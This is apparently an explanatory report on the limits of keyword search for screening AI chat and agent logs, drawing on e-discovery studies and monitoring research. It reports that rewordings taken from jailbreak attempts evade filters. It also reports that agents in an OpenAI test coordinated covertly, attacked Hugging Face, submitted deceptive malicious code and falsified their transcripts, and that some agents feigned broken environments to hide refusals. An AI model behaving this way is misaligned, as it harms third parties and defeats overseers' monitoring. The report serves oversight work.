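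The reworded set had 1,712 harmful prompts. Some used slang, technical terms, dialect or misspellings, others gave a respectable reason for asking, and the rest used tricks copied from real attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards. The set also had 536 harmless prompts, which contained either the same tricks or alarming words. At a false positive rate of about 4.5%, the word-based classifier missed 76% of the harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 missed about 60%. These error rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose the rewordings to make harmful prompts look harmless and harmless ones look harmful.

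Mishra and colleagues also measured how often the chatbots refused harmful prompts. The chatbots answered or sidestepped 35% of the prompts with surface changes, such as slang and misspellings, but 95% of those that gave a respectable reason for the request. Giving a reason might work less well against a word list than against the chatbots, because the prompt can still contain the original term.

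### Other languages and longer conversations

An English word list covers almost no terms in other languages, apart from names and borrowed words. Translating the list helps only if someone also adds local slang and the different ways of writing each language. Many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters, for example, and may mix in English.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five open systems, from a keyword lexicon to two recent multilingual classifiers, on HateCheck-style tests in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than individual native speakers at separating hateful sentences from harmless ones with similar wording. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

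Sabadin and colleagues argue that harmful acts, such as demanding money or asking a child to keep a secret, recur in every language, though the words differ. They expect a detector that recognises acts to work more evenly across languages, but there are no test sets yet to check this for scams or grooming.

Grooming also shows how harm can build up over many messages. The paper cites an earlier analysis of 24 chat logs between convicted groomers and adults posing as children. Much of what the groomers wrote was praise, small talk and questions about daily life, none of which belongs on a word list. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming from an unknown adult but innocent from an older brother planning a surprise present. Telling the two apart requires knowing who wrote the message and what came before it.

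A filter that checks messages one at a time can't use context from other messages. Shukla and colleagues sent AutoMod 100 hateful comments on their own, then mixed them with 100 harmless ones. It blocked the same 35 both times. A word search could look for combinations of terms across a whole conversation, such as "hours", "tax" and "bank details" in the invoice example. That would find the user who never mentioned an invoice, but also many people asking about payslips or mortgages.

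### Lengthening the list

The obvious response to missing synonyms is to add them. A thesaurus is one source, and word embeddings are another. An embedding represents each word as a vector learned from the company it keeps in a large body of text. The similarity of two words with vectors **a** and **b** is

similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (length of **a** × length of **b**)

and the software suggests the words most similar to each listed term. For "invoice" these might include "bill", "receipt" and "payment". Embeddings also pick up related words that aren't synonyms, and even opposites, since "cheap" and "expensive" appear in much the same sentences. "Bill" is an actual synonym, but it is also a man's name and a proposed law.

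The extra false alarms can easily outweigh the extra finds. In the worked example of 100 million conversations, the list covered 60% of the 10,000 harmful ones and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. If adding synonyms raised the coverage to 70% and the false positive rate to 3%, the same search and closer reader would confirm another 765 harmful conversations, but the reader would have about two million more conversations to read. Not counting the search itself, each additional find would take about 2,600 close readings, compared with an average of about 219 for the original list.

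These figures are invented, but an operator can get real ones before adopting a longer list. Counting how often each candidate word occurs in a sample of ordinary conversations shows roughly how much reading it would add. "Bill" would add too much in most archives, while a rare technical synonym might add almost none. Estimating how many more harmful conversations a word would find is harder, because it requires harmful examples that weren't found using the old list.

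Expanding the keyword list does little to catch indirect requests. "What should I send a client who hasn't paid me yet?" contains only common words, and adding "client" or "paid" to the list would flag a large share of business conversations. Embeddings also lack any slang that appeared after they were trained. People can propose more terms themselves or generate them with a language model, but either method requires guessing how strangers will phrase things. Lawyers preparing search terms for lawsuits have also found this difficult.

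### Keyword lists for spotting refusals

Most tests of plain keyword lists on chatbot text are about detecting refusals. Researchers often count how many harmful requests a model refuses by searching its replies for phrases such as "I can't". Refusals should be easy to detect this way, since their wording varies far less than that of harmful requests.

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, compared a keyword list with trained models on labelled replies. Their measure was the F1 score, which is 100 for a perfect detector and combines precision and recall as

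F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The replies tested were answers to prompts designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, and many such replies are hard to classify. The keyword list scored 71.0, a model trained specifically to detect refusals scored 74.3, WildGuard scored 92.8 and GPT-4 scored 98.1. A score of 71 could mean, for instance, about 71% precision and 71% recall.

Mishra and colleagues examined 135 replies to harmful prompts in which a phrase list had found no refusal. Only 13 of them gave harmful help. Most of the others gave a partial or cleaned-up answer, or refused in words that weren't on the list. The UK AI Security Institute also ran into refusals in unlisted words when it searched agent logs.

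Keyword lists don't always do worse than a model. *INSEP* (2026) compares a keyword matcher with a language-model judge on replies from two chatbots, each given 500 harmful prompts. The two methods agreed on 88% of one chatbot's replies and 65% of the other's. The researchers read the roughly 60 disagreements for the first chatbot and found that the judge was wrong in 37. In one, the judge recorded a refusal although the reply gave steps for stealing a neighbour's Christmas decorations. For the second chatbot, the keyword matcher missed evasive replies that never answered the question.

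### Harmless text that contains a listed word

HateCheck also includes 1,165 harmless sentences, many of which share their wording with hateful ones. Some deny a hateful statement, some quote one to condemn it, and some use a slur in a friendly way within the group it refers to. The two BERT models and Perspective wrongly flagged 87% to 96% of the denials, 67% to 84% of the condemning quotations and 61% to 72% of the friendly uses of slurs. They flagged at most 2% of harmless swearing. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the detectors could distinguish hateful from harmless uses of some swear words but had partly learned the simple rule that slurs are hateful. A word list always applies that rule, so it would flag every sentence that contained a listed slur.

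Quotation remains a problem for newer models. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* reports error rates of 94% for Llama-3, 77% for Mistral and 85% for Flan-T5 on sentences that quote hate to condemn it. Llama-3 did worst on these sentences even though it was the best of the three at reading altered spelling. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a version for Southeast Asian languages, also found that models regularly mishandle harmless replies to hate speech. Teachers, journalists and victims of abuse would cause similar false alarms in chatbot logs when they paste in a message and ask for help with it.

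Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o write educational or supportive sentences using 20 sensitive expressions. Twitch's rules allow such uses when the intent is clear. Its AutoMod filter, which missed most hateful comments, still blocked 89.5% of these harmless sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

Figures of speech also cause false alarms. One prompt used by Mishra and colleagues asks for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay's opening paragraph, and the chatbot Gemma 3 refused it. Trained detectors can learn to avoid many of these errors. Karne tested several on 250 harmless prompts such as "how do I kill a Python process", a question about stopping a program, and they wrongly flagged between 0% and 4%. But when Karne trained Qwen3Guard further on harmful requests, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 14%. Adding harmless training examples with the same alarming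 words lowered the rate to about 5% in the best version that kept good recall on indirect requests.

Some false alarms come from careless matching and are easy to prevent. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a keyword scorer that matched "harm" in "harmless" and "drug" in "drugstore" because it didn't check where words begin and end. It also counted "harmful" and "illegal" when a chatbot used them to explain a refusal, and one polite refusal scored 30 points. Checking word boundaries would prevent the partial-word matches, and searching users' messages separately from the chatbot's replies would keep refusals out of the results. Even with both changes, a dangerous answer that used none of the listed words would score zero.

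## Studies of keyword search in legal document collections

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The lawyers often agree on search terms, run them on a company's stored files and read the matches, much as a safety team would with an AI log. Lawyers have also argued over search terms for ChatGPT logs. Researchers have measured how many relevant documents such searches miss in collections of up to seven million records. In the best-known test, the lawyers believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents but had found about 20%.

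### The 1985 test

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied a company defending itself in a large lawsuit. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, later identified the lawsuit as a $237 million case over the building of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system. The company had stored nearly 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, in an IBM search program called STAIRS. Users could search for single words, for words near one another, or for terms joined by AND, OR and NOT (Boolean queries).

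The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case and the software turned the requests into queries and sent the results to the lawyer who had made the request. The lawyer rated each document and could ask for further searches as often as necessary. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

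The researchers then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. Most requests had only 100 to 200 relevant documents, or 0.25% to 0.5% of the collection, and a random sample of the whole collection turned up none of the missing ones. So they sampled where missing documents were most likely to be. If a query was "A AND B AND C AND D", they looked at documents that contained A, B and C but not D, then A, B and D but not C, and so on. Dropping one, two or three of the four terms in every possible way gives 14 separate groups. They also added synonyms. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their own search results.

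The researchers measured precision and recall on 40 requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. Recall for single requests ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The recall figures are upper limits, because a relevant document outside the sampled groups did not count as a miss.

The lawyers were confident partly because precision was high. They saw only what the search returned, and about four-fifths of it was relevant. When the lawyers repeated five of the searches themselves, their recall averaged 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

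### Why the searches missed so much

Blair and Maron blame the missed documents on the assumption that a searcher can predict the words in a relevant document. One request concerned an accident, and the query used "accident" along with several names. Other relevant documents referred to it as an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", and often left out the names. The minutes of one meeting about it began, "We all know why we're here". People who were involved, and perhaps at fault, tended to use euphemisms.

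Another request used the phrase "trap correction". The researchers found the same thing called "wire warp" in some documents, the "shunt correction system" in others, and the "Roman circle method" in documents by its inventor. It had also been tested in another city under the name "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing these names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

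Searches for the misspellings "guage", "flatening" and "correspondance" also each found relevant documents that searches for the correct spelling had missed. Approximate matching would catch these misspellings, but it wouldn't match "trap correction" with "air truck".

The use of AND caused further losses. A single common word could match more than 10,000 documents, too many for the lawyers to read, so the searchers added terms to narrow the results. In an example from the paper, a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of one word, which is in 70% of the relevant documents, and a 50% chance of thinking of a second, which is in 60% of them. The chance that a query joining both words finds a given relevant document is

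0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

With five terms and a probability of 0.7 at every step, it falls to 0.7^10, or 2.8%. This calculation treats the words as independent, which exaggerates the loss because words about the same subject tend to occur together.

A safety team's list would normally flag any conversation with at least one listed term, so it would avoid this loss. Blair says most of the missed documents were in the sampled groups, so they contained some of the query's terms or synonyms for them. A search for documents with any one of the terms would have found some of these, perhaps many, but people would have had to read far more documents. The 20% figure may therefore be too pessimistic for a team that can have a model read every hit.

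### The argument over the 20% figure

IBM had claimed recall of 80% to 90%, based on its internal studies. Earlier academic tests had also been favourable, but Blair and Maron point out that these used fewer than 760 documents. In a collection that small, a searcher can use broad terms and still read everything that matches.

Gerard Salton, who had run one of those tests, did not dispute that recall was low. In a passage Blair quotes, he argued that the result was typical of working search systems and even represented "a high-order of retrieval effectiveness". If he was right, low recall was a general problem with searching large collections, and replacing STAIRS with another method of the time would not have solved it.

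Supporters of full-text search often cited a study by Tenopir, who searched fewer than 1,000 articles from the *Harvard Business Review* and got much better results. Tenopir compared four kinds of search and counted only the relevant documents that at least one of them had found, so documents that all four missed could not lower the score. Blair argues that this is a general problem with measuring recall, because a less thorough check for missed documents makes the original search look better. A company that checks its own word list therefore has an incentive not to look too hard for what the list missed.

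### Negotiated queries at TREC

NIST, which ran the speech evaluations, also runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests of search methods. Baron, a lawyer at the US National Archives who knew of Blair and Maron's study, approached NIST in late 2004 about a legal version, and the TREC Legal Track began in 2006. Its early tests used 6.9 million records from tobacco companies, mostly scans with machine-extracted text. Lawyers invented lawsuits and wrote requests for documents. Then, acting as plaintiff and defendant, they negotiated a Boolean query for each request.

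*Experiments with the Negotiated Boolean Queries of the TREC 2007 Legal Discovery Track* (Tomlinson, 2008) gives the example of a request for scientific studies of indoor air quality and health. The defendant proposed searching for "health effect" or "health effects" within ten words of "air quality". The plaintiff wanted every document that contained a word such as "study" or "research" and either "air quality" or "health", which matched 858,700 records. They agreed to require one of the same words for research, plus "air quality" within 15 words of "health".

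In 2007, the final queries had an average recall of 22%, compared with more than 32% for the plaintiffs' versions. The table shows the averages for 26 requests in 2008, taken from *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track* by Oard, Hedin and colleagues.

| Query | Documents matched | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's proposal | 3,180 | 41% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's reply | 219,606 | 23% | 43% |
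| First compromise | 93,190 | 24% | 33% |
| Final query | 40,402 | 28% | 24% |

The final, negotiated queries found just over half as many relevant documents as the plaintiffs' own queries would have. They did somewhat better on documents that assessors considered highly relevant, finding 33% of them on average, but the plaintiffs' queries found 57%. Recall for individual final queries ranged from 0.1% to 88%, so an operator can't assume that a new keyword list will perform like the last one.

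In 2007, no other automatic method found more relevant documents than the final Boolean query when limited to the same number of results. Most of these methods scored every document on how well its words matched the request and returned the highest-scoring ones. Ranked searches can return more results, however, and one of Tomlinson's reached 42% recall at 25,000 results per request, about five times as many as the average final query matched. In 2008, several methods found more relevant documents than the final queries with the same number of results. The best, a combination of rankings from the University of Waterloo, found 33% of the relevant documents, compared with 24% for the final queries.

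The largest improvement came in a separate 2008 test, in which teams could question the lawyer who decided what was relevant. For a request about the retail marketing of cigarettes, the search company H5 reached 62% recall with 81% precision. The final negotiated query found 7% of the relevant documents, and the plaintiff's query found 22%. H5 used 485 of the 600 minutes allowed with the lawyer, while no other team used more than 105. H5 also submitted 608,807 documents, over seven times as many as the final query matched. Its recall was 77% on records whose extracted text was at least 95% accurate, so poor scans accounted for some of its misses.

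### Problems in measuring recall

TREC's recall figures depend on who judged the documents. When new assessors reviewed documents that earlier ones had called relevant, they agreed on fewer than six in ten. In the test that H5 won, teams could appeal an assessor's judgment, and the lawyer in charge of the request upheld 79% of the appeals. These reversals raised H5's F1 score from about 43 to 71 without any change in its search results.

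Sampling added more uncertainty. For one request used in both 2007 and 2008, the estimated number of relevant documents rose from 83 to about 36,800. Oard and colleagues could not tell how much of the change came from the assessors, from sampling error or from the wider range of documents sampled in the second year. A search that found 80 relevant documents would have had about 96% recall by the first estimate and 0.2% by the second.

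The main tests also counted a document as irrelevant if no search had returned it, which tends to overstate recall. In the test with access to lawyers, the organisers sampled the whole collection instead. On the cigarette marketing request, their counts imply that about 210,000 relevant documents, over a quarter of the total, were missed by every team and every automatic search.

A sample drawn from the whole collection worked there because 11% of the records were relevant. According to TREC (2007), simple random samples are usually too inaccurate when relevant documents are rare. Harmful conversations were rare in the worked example on screening.

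### Classifiers trained on reviewers' decisions

Since then, many lawyers have turned to technology-assisted review. Reviewers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a classifier learns from their decisions and scores the rest. In one version, continuous active learning, reviewers read the highest-scoring unread documents and the classifier retrains as they go. The classifier can learn that "wire warp" is a sign of relevance without anyone putting it on a keyword list, provided reviewers find a relevant document that uses the phrase.

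Grossman and Cormack (2011) analysed TREC's 2009 results on a collection of 569,034 emails in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*. They concluded that two teams using technology-assisted review did better than TREC's assessors would have done by reading everything. Depending on the request, the teams' results ranged from 69% recall with 88% precision to 87% recall with 67% precision. The human reviewers missed 20% to 75% of the relevant documents, according to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*.

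These figures are far above the 22% and 24% for negotiated queries, but the collections and requests differed, and the teams put in much more work. Some of the top results at TREC came from elaborate Boolean searches, so the extra work may explain as much of the gain as machine learning does.

Human review can also reduce a classifier's advantage. Grossman and Cormack (2021) note that when people screen a classifier's results, precision rises but recall falls. This effect is central to a dispute about language models.

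### Language models as reviewers

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two Relativity products on 45,004 documents from opioid lawsuits. It reported 88% recall and 29% precision for a language-model reviewer, and 64% recall and 39% precision for a process built on a trained classifier. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents to provide the correct answers. Only 73 were relevant, so the 95% confidence intervals for recall are wide, at 78% to 94% for the language-model reviewer and 52% to 75% for the classifier process.

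Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, argue that the comparison between the classifier and the language model was unfair. The classifier's selections counted only if junior reviewers also accepted them, while the language model's counted directly. The junior reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no system could score much above 66% after their screening. If the reviewers screen both systems' selections, the classifier finds 64% of the relevant documents and the language model 60%. Without screening, the figures are 97% and 88%.

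The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the classifier had sent 34,409 of the 45,004 documents to the reviewers. Cormack and Grossman's stronger evidence comes from a classifier they designed and trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions. It roughly matched the language model and took eight seconds to train and run once the documents were converted to vectors. Cormack and Grossman have an interest in the outcome. Their result suggests that a small classifier may be a serious alternative to a word list for a first search, although neither study tested a word list.

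Language models are also making it cheaper to review more documents. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who priced review by both language models and lawyers put language models in a cheaper band. When review is cheaper, there is less reason to narrow a query so much that it misses most of the relevant documents.

### How far better searching raises recall

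Salton (1986) lists several ways to broaden a search, such as cutting off word endings and adding synonyms or related terms. In the TREC results, moving from the final queries to the plaintiffs' broader ones raised average recall from 24% to 43%, but it also meant reading over five times as many documents. When Tomlinson doubled the distances allowed between words in the 2007 queries, recall rose only from 22% to 24%.

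Searching again helps only if the searcher learns something about what the first attempt missed. Blair and Maron's lawyers revised their queries repeatedly, but the requests with the most substantial revisions still averaged only 24% recall. The researchers did better by sampling documents the queries had not returned. They added 26 useful words and phrases to the original 3 for one request, and 44 to the original 4 for another. Neither study measured how much a search team could raise its recall by sampling this way before settling on a list.

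Software that learns from judged documents has had mixed results. In a 2008 TREC test, the typical search that used earlier judgments had 12% recall, compared with 18% for the typical search without them and 23% for the Boolean query. Tomlinson (2009), in *Experiments with the Negotiated Boolean Queries of the TREC 2008 Legal Track*, merged a search that used earlier judgments with the Boolean query. Recall rose substantially on some requests and did not fall much on any.

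Language models can also write the queries, though the evidence comes from medicine. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) found that model-written queries for medical studies had about 15% lower recall on average than queries written by people. An earlier study found gaps of 35% and 60%. Newer models may have closed the gap, but queries that only match human ones would still miss some wording, because people can't foresee all of it.

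### How AI logs differ

A keyword search has more text to match in a legal document than in a short chatbot request. The documents in Blair and Maron's collection averaged about 10,000 characters, while a harmful request may be a single sentence. Long conversations and agent transcripts are closer in length to legal documents, or longer. Wording also varies more in AI logs, because chatbot users write in many languages and don't share a vocabulary as a company's engineers do. A lawyer can ask those engineers what they called a part, but a safety team can't ask chatbot users which terms they used.

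Harmful content is also much rarer than the documents lawyers look for. In the 2009 TREC emails, between 0.3% and 1.5% of documents were relevant to each request, and the median was 0.6%. At that median, a classifier with 87% recall and 67% precision wrongly flags about 0.25% of irrelevant documents. If it kept the same recall and false positive rate on an archive where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, about one in 30 flagged conversations would be harmful.

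Some chatbot users also choose their words to avoid notice. The employees in the BART case used euphemisms even though they probably weren't thinking about later keyword searches. Someone who knows that a company scans its logs has more reason to avoid obvious terms and can try new wording until the chatbot answers.

One difference between legal documents and chatbot logs may make keyword search work better on the logs. The people at the meeting that began "We all know why we're here" didn't need to name the accident, but a chatbot knows little about a new user's situation. The user therefore usually has to explain what they want, and the explanation may well contain a listed term.

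## Keyword searches run on real chatbot and agent logs

In August 2026, investigators reported that they had found nearly all the AI agents that used an unauthorised message board, mainly by searching logs for a single file path. An agent couldn't use the board without that path appearing in its log. A search for words such as "sorry" had done much worse at finding agents that refused a task, because a refusal can be worded in many ways.

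Both searches covered logs from tests, not from ordinary use. In a copyright case, OpenAI proposed running search terms over a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, but the court ordered it to hand over the whole sample.

### Refusals in unexpected words

Dubois and colleagues chose "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" as search terms after reading some of the agents' low-scoring attempts at hacking exercises. Several agents had declined to take important steps, often calling them "too dangerous". The terms came from real refusals, but only from the few that the researchers had read in a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models.

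Some agents gave up without saying that they were refusing, claiming instead that the exercise was unsolvable or that something was wrong with their computing environment. A word list could hardly separate these cases from honest failures, because an agent in a broken environment would write much the same thing.

The researchers replaced the list with a language model that labeled each transcript as no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or persistent refusal. The model had to read the whole transcript because an agent may refuse at first and then do the task. A search for "sorry" gives the same result whether or not the agent later complied.

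To test the model, one researcher labelled 400 samples by hand. The model's F1 score for detecting whether the agent had refused at all was 0.998, where 1 is perfect, which amounts to about one mistake in the 400 samples. It chose the correct label out of four 99% of the time. These scores are for Sonnet 4, although the guide names GPT-5 as the scanning model. The researchers also widened the definition of indirect refusal after looking at the results, so the scores might be lower on new transcripts. They give no score for the three-word search on the same samples, which would have shown its recall.

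When a search reports only its hits, Dubois and colleagues advise reading a sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. They also recommend sampling separately from each category, in which case the counts have to be scaled to the size of each category before calculating recall. Suppose a search flags 100 of the 1,247 transcripts, and a researcher reads 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones. If 45 of the flagged transcripts and 2 of the unflagged ones contain refusals, there are about 90 refusals among all the flagged transcripts and about 46 (4% of 1,147) among the unflagged ones, so the recall is about 66%. Using the unscaled counts, 45 of 47, would give 96%.

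The guide also suggests running a keyword search and a language model side by side and reading the transcripts on which they disagree. This takes less reading than a random sample, but it can't reveal refusals that both methods missed.

A keyword list for chatbot conversations needs different test material. One public source is WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations released in 2024. For collections like this, Dubois and colleagues advise finding out whether the users knew they were being recorded. People who know may avoid some subjects or choose their words more carefully, so a list's recall on a public collection may differ from its recall on private chats.

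### The pattern scanner in Inspect Scout

Dubois and colleagues ran both searches in Inspect Scout, an open-source program that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with the company Meridian Labs. According to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the program can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel. Meridian Labs' *Grep Scanner* describes the part of the program that does string searches.

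By default, the scanner looks for the exact characters the user typed, ignoring capitalization. If the user enters a list of terms, it counts every match for any of them. For each match, it displays up to 50 characters on either side and links to the message. Users can restrict the search to certain messages, such as those from the agent, or extend it to the commands the agent gave its tools and the results. They can also sort their terms into named groups, such as "errors" and "security", to get a separate count for each.

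These settings affect both false alarms and misses. Unless the user turns on whole-word matching, a search for "hell" also finds "hello" and "shell", and "shell" comes up constantly in hacking exercises. A literal search for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe misses the phrase when it has a curly one. No documented option allows for misspellings in general, but a user can write a pattern that covers particular variants.

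Meridian Labs' *Examples* includes a refusal search with a slightly different list: "too dangerous", "cannot", "I'm not able to" and "I can't". Meridian Labs warns that this kind of search produces more false positives than a language model would, but calls it "dramatically cheaper" and suggests passing the hits to a model. The model could reject false alarms, such as an agent remarking that a program cannot open a file. But it couldn't recover refusals that the list missed, which were the main problem for Dubois and colleagues.

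Meridian Labs recommends always using a pattern where one can do the whole job, because it is faster and cheaper. Its example is text that software produces, such as the "command not found" error a terminal prints when an agent tries to run a program that isn't installed. Agents vary their wording, but a given terminal always prints this error in the same format, so a pattern can find every such message and extract the name of the missing program.

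### Finding the agents behind an attack

The investigators who searched for a file path relied on the same regularity. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

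During the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or its internal systems.

The investigators could measure what this selection missed because OpenAI had separately saved the contents of the message board, a second record of the same events with more than 70,000 messages and files. They drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators matched only three of these to agents in their transcripts. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and matched six.

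Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, so OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced only 25% of them to the selected transcripts, although the selection was aimed at the attack. The true share was probably a little higher, perhaps 30%, because the tracing sometimes missed an author who was there.

For the third visit, OpenAI searched for the path of the folder that served as the message board, followed by "zz", the letters that agents used to begin their messages. This matched 1,196 transcripts from the week of the attack. Including the first selection and allowing for overlap, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts.

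They drew another 100 random messages. This time they found the exact action that wrote 93 of them, and they linked six more to an agent in the set without finding the action. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Linking 99 of 100 messages to these agents gives a 95% confidence interval from about 94.6% to nearly 100%, so the sample alone supports "about 95% or more" rather than "well over 95%".

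With the larger set, the investigators could also see which agents had written and read each message, which let them work out the order of events. They discovered that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts.

### Why a path can work better than a word list

To read or post a message, an agent had to give the board's path in a command. It couldn't paraphrase the path, and a misspelled one would have led somewhere else. Term coverage was therefore close to 100% for activity on that one board.

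Most of the intrusion indicators belonged to a particular step of the attack. The agents had specialised, and some spent their time coordinating others, so an agent could contribute a lot without mentioning the systems or weaknesses that OpenAI had listed.

The two selections don't cleanly compare words with paths, because OpenAI's indicators for the first selection already included the message board's path. Searching the same logs for transcripts containing any of those indicators should have found at least the 1,196 that the path alone matched later, so the first selection must have been narrower in some other way. OpenAI may have searched only some of the logs, or kept only transcripts with several indicators, but Wijk and colleagues don't say which. If OpenAI required several indicators, it had the same problem as Blair and Maron's lawyers, who lost relevant documents each time they joined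 another term with AND.

A safety team also can't search for an exact path until someone has discovered that the path matters, whereas it can write a word list before an incident, when it knows roughly what it fears but not how an agent would do it. A compromise is to search for something more general that the behaviour requires. Dubois and colleagues suggest this for rare behaviour. To find agents that cheat by looking up answers online, they suggest flagging every transcript with internet use and then reading those. Anthropic's search for IP addresses and web addresses, described earlier, worked in much the same way.

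Keyword searches suit agent logs better than chatbot logs because agents have to use exact file names, web addresses and commands to get anything done. A person asking a chatbot for help with a crime can use ordinary language that doesn't have to contain any particular string.

### What the path search left out

The investigators tested their transcripts against messages from the board that OpenAI had searched for. The test therefore couldn't reveal agents that communicated only through other channels, of which there were several. Agents had set up another board elsewhere about five hours before the main one, and some shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the same software repository. The investigators believed that channels outside the repository carried only a small minority of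 the unauthorised communication.

They also had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search the transcripts for other channels. It missed one, which was found only when the model was looking for attempts to delete or edit messages. Searching for a related behaviour can reveal gaps in the original search with little extra effort.

Another limitation is that the test counted messages, not agents. An agent that posted a thousand messages was a thousand times as likely to appear in the sample as an agent that posted one. Even if the transcripts covered 99% of messages, they could have left out more than 1% of the agents if those agents posted little.

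Most of the transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because restarts had erased it, and some ended too early. The investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contained entries that the agents had falsified, which a string search can't distinguish from genuine ones. The falsifications that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

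The board's contents also needed filtering. The folder held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with "zz". The investigators limited their main analysis to those 1.2 million. They and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million, partly through a random sample, and found no sign that these were deliberate messages. Dubois and colleagues recommend this kind of check on unflagged items, and it was possible here because one person at OpenAI had access to the full set.

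### Reading what the search selected

The path showed that an agent had used the board, but someone had to read the transcript to find out what the agent had done there. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack, so if the aim was to find attackers, about four in ten of the transcripts were false alarms.

Agents often began a message with a conventional word such as "ASK", "HELP" or "RESULT", so the investigators could use string patterns to sort about 70,000 entries into five types. The patterns were less useful where the agents had no fixed convention. The investigators couldn't find a good rule for messages addressed to a particular agent, so they used a strict one that probably misses many. Their pattern for a rarer kind of message matched 351 entries, most of which they expected to be false positives. They needed a language model with access to the surrounding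 text to decide which project a message belonged to.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 worth of model credits, which OpenAI provided free. This comes to about $300 per transcript, which covered twelve separate passes, each looking for a different kind of behaviour, as well as tracing messages and other analysis. One pass over one transcript therefore cost at most about $26.

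At that price, reading 20,000 equally long transcripts once would cost about $500,000, and OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents. The path search took very little computation and reduced the number of transcripts to read to 1,196. The saving may have been smaller than these figures suggest, because agents that never found the board may have had shorter transcripts.

The model's reading was unreliable. It overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and it reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The pass that looked for falsified entries missed several. The investigators spot-checked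 the models' analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages. The set included nearly all the relevant agents, so in this case the model's reading probably caused more of the misses than the search did.

### Compressed ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI can't simply run a string search on its older ChatGPT conversations. In a court filing of November 24, 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses conversations before moving them to long-term "offline" storage. A few details, such as the date, stay searchable, but the text does not. To find every user mention of "The New York Times", OpenAI would have to decompress and process billions of conversations.

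The worked example on screening assumed that searching a conversation costs a thousandth as much as reading it closely. In a compressed archive, most of the search cost probably comes from extracting the text, which costs about the same for one term as for a thousand, so it makes sense to search for the whole list in one pass. If the safety team learns about another slang term a month later, it has to go through the whole archive again. An operator could avoid this by searching conversations before compressing them, or by keeping an index of the words in each one, but an index takes up space and has to be updated whenever a user deletes a chat.

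OpenAI was resisting demands for more logs, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty. Decompression alone doesn't have to take long. If 10 billion conversations average 10 kilobytes each and one processor core can decompress 200 megabytes a second, that core would finish all 100 terabytes in about six days, and a hundred cores would need less than two hours. Fetching the files from offline storage could take much longer, but the filing doesn't break the work down by step. OpenAI began preparing 20 million conversations for the court case in August 2025 and still hadn't finished by December 10. That work included removing names and other identifying details, which a safety team might not have to do before searching its own company's logs.

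### The dispute over search terms

The court case is a set of copyright lawsuits against OpenAI by The New York Times, other news organisations and authors. In May 2024, the news organisations asked for chat logs related to their articles. Since nobody could search the whole archive directly, the two sides agreed to use a sample. The news organisations first proposed 1.4 billion conversations and later asked the court for 120 million, before agreeing to 20 million.

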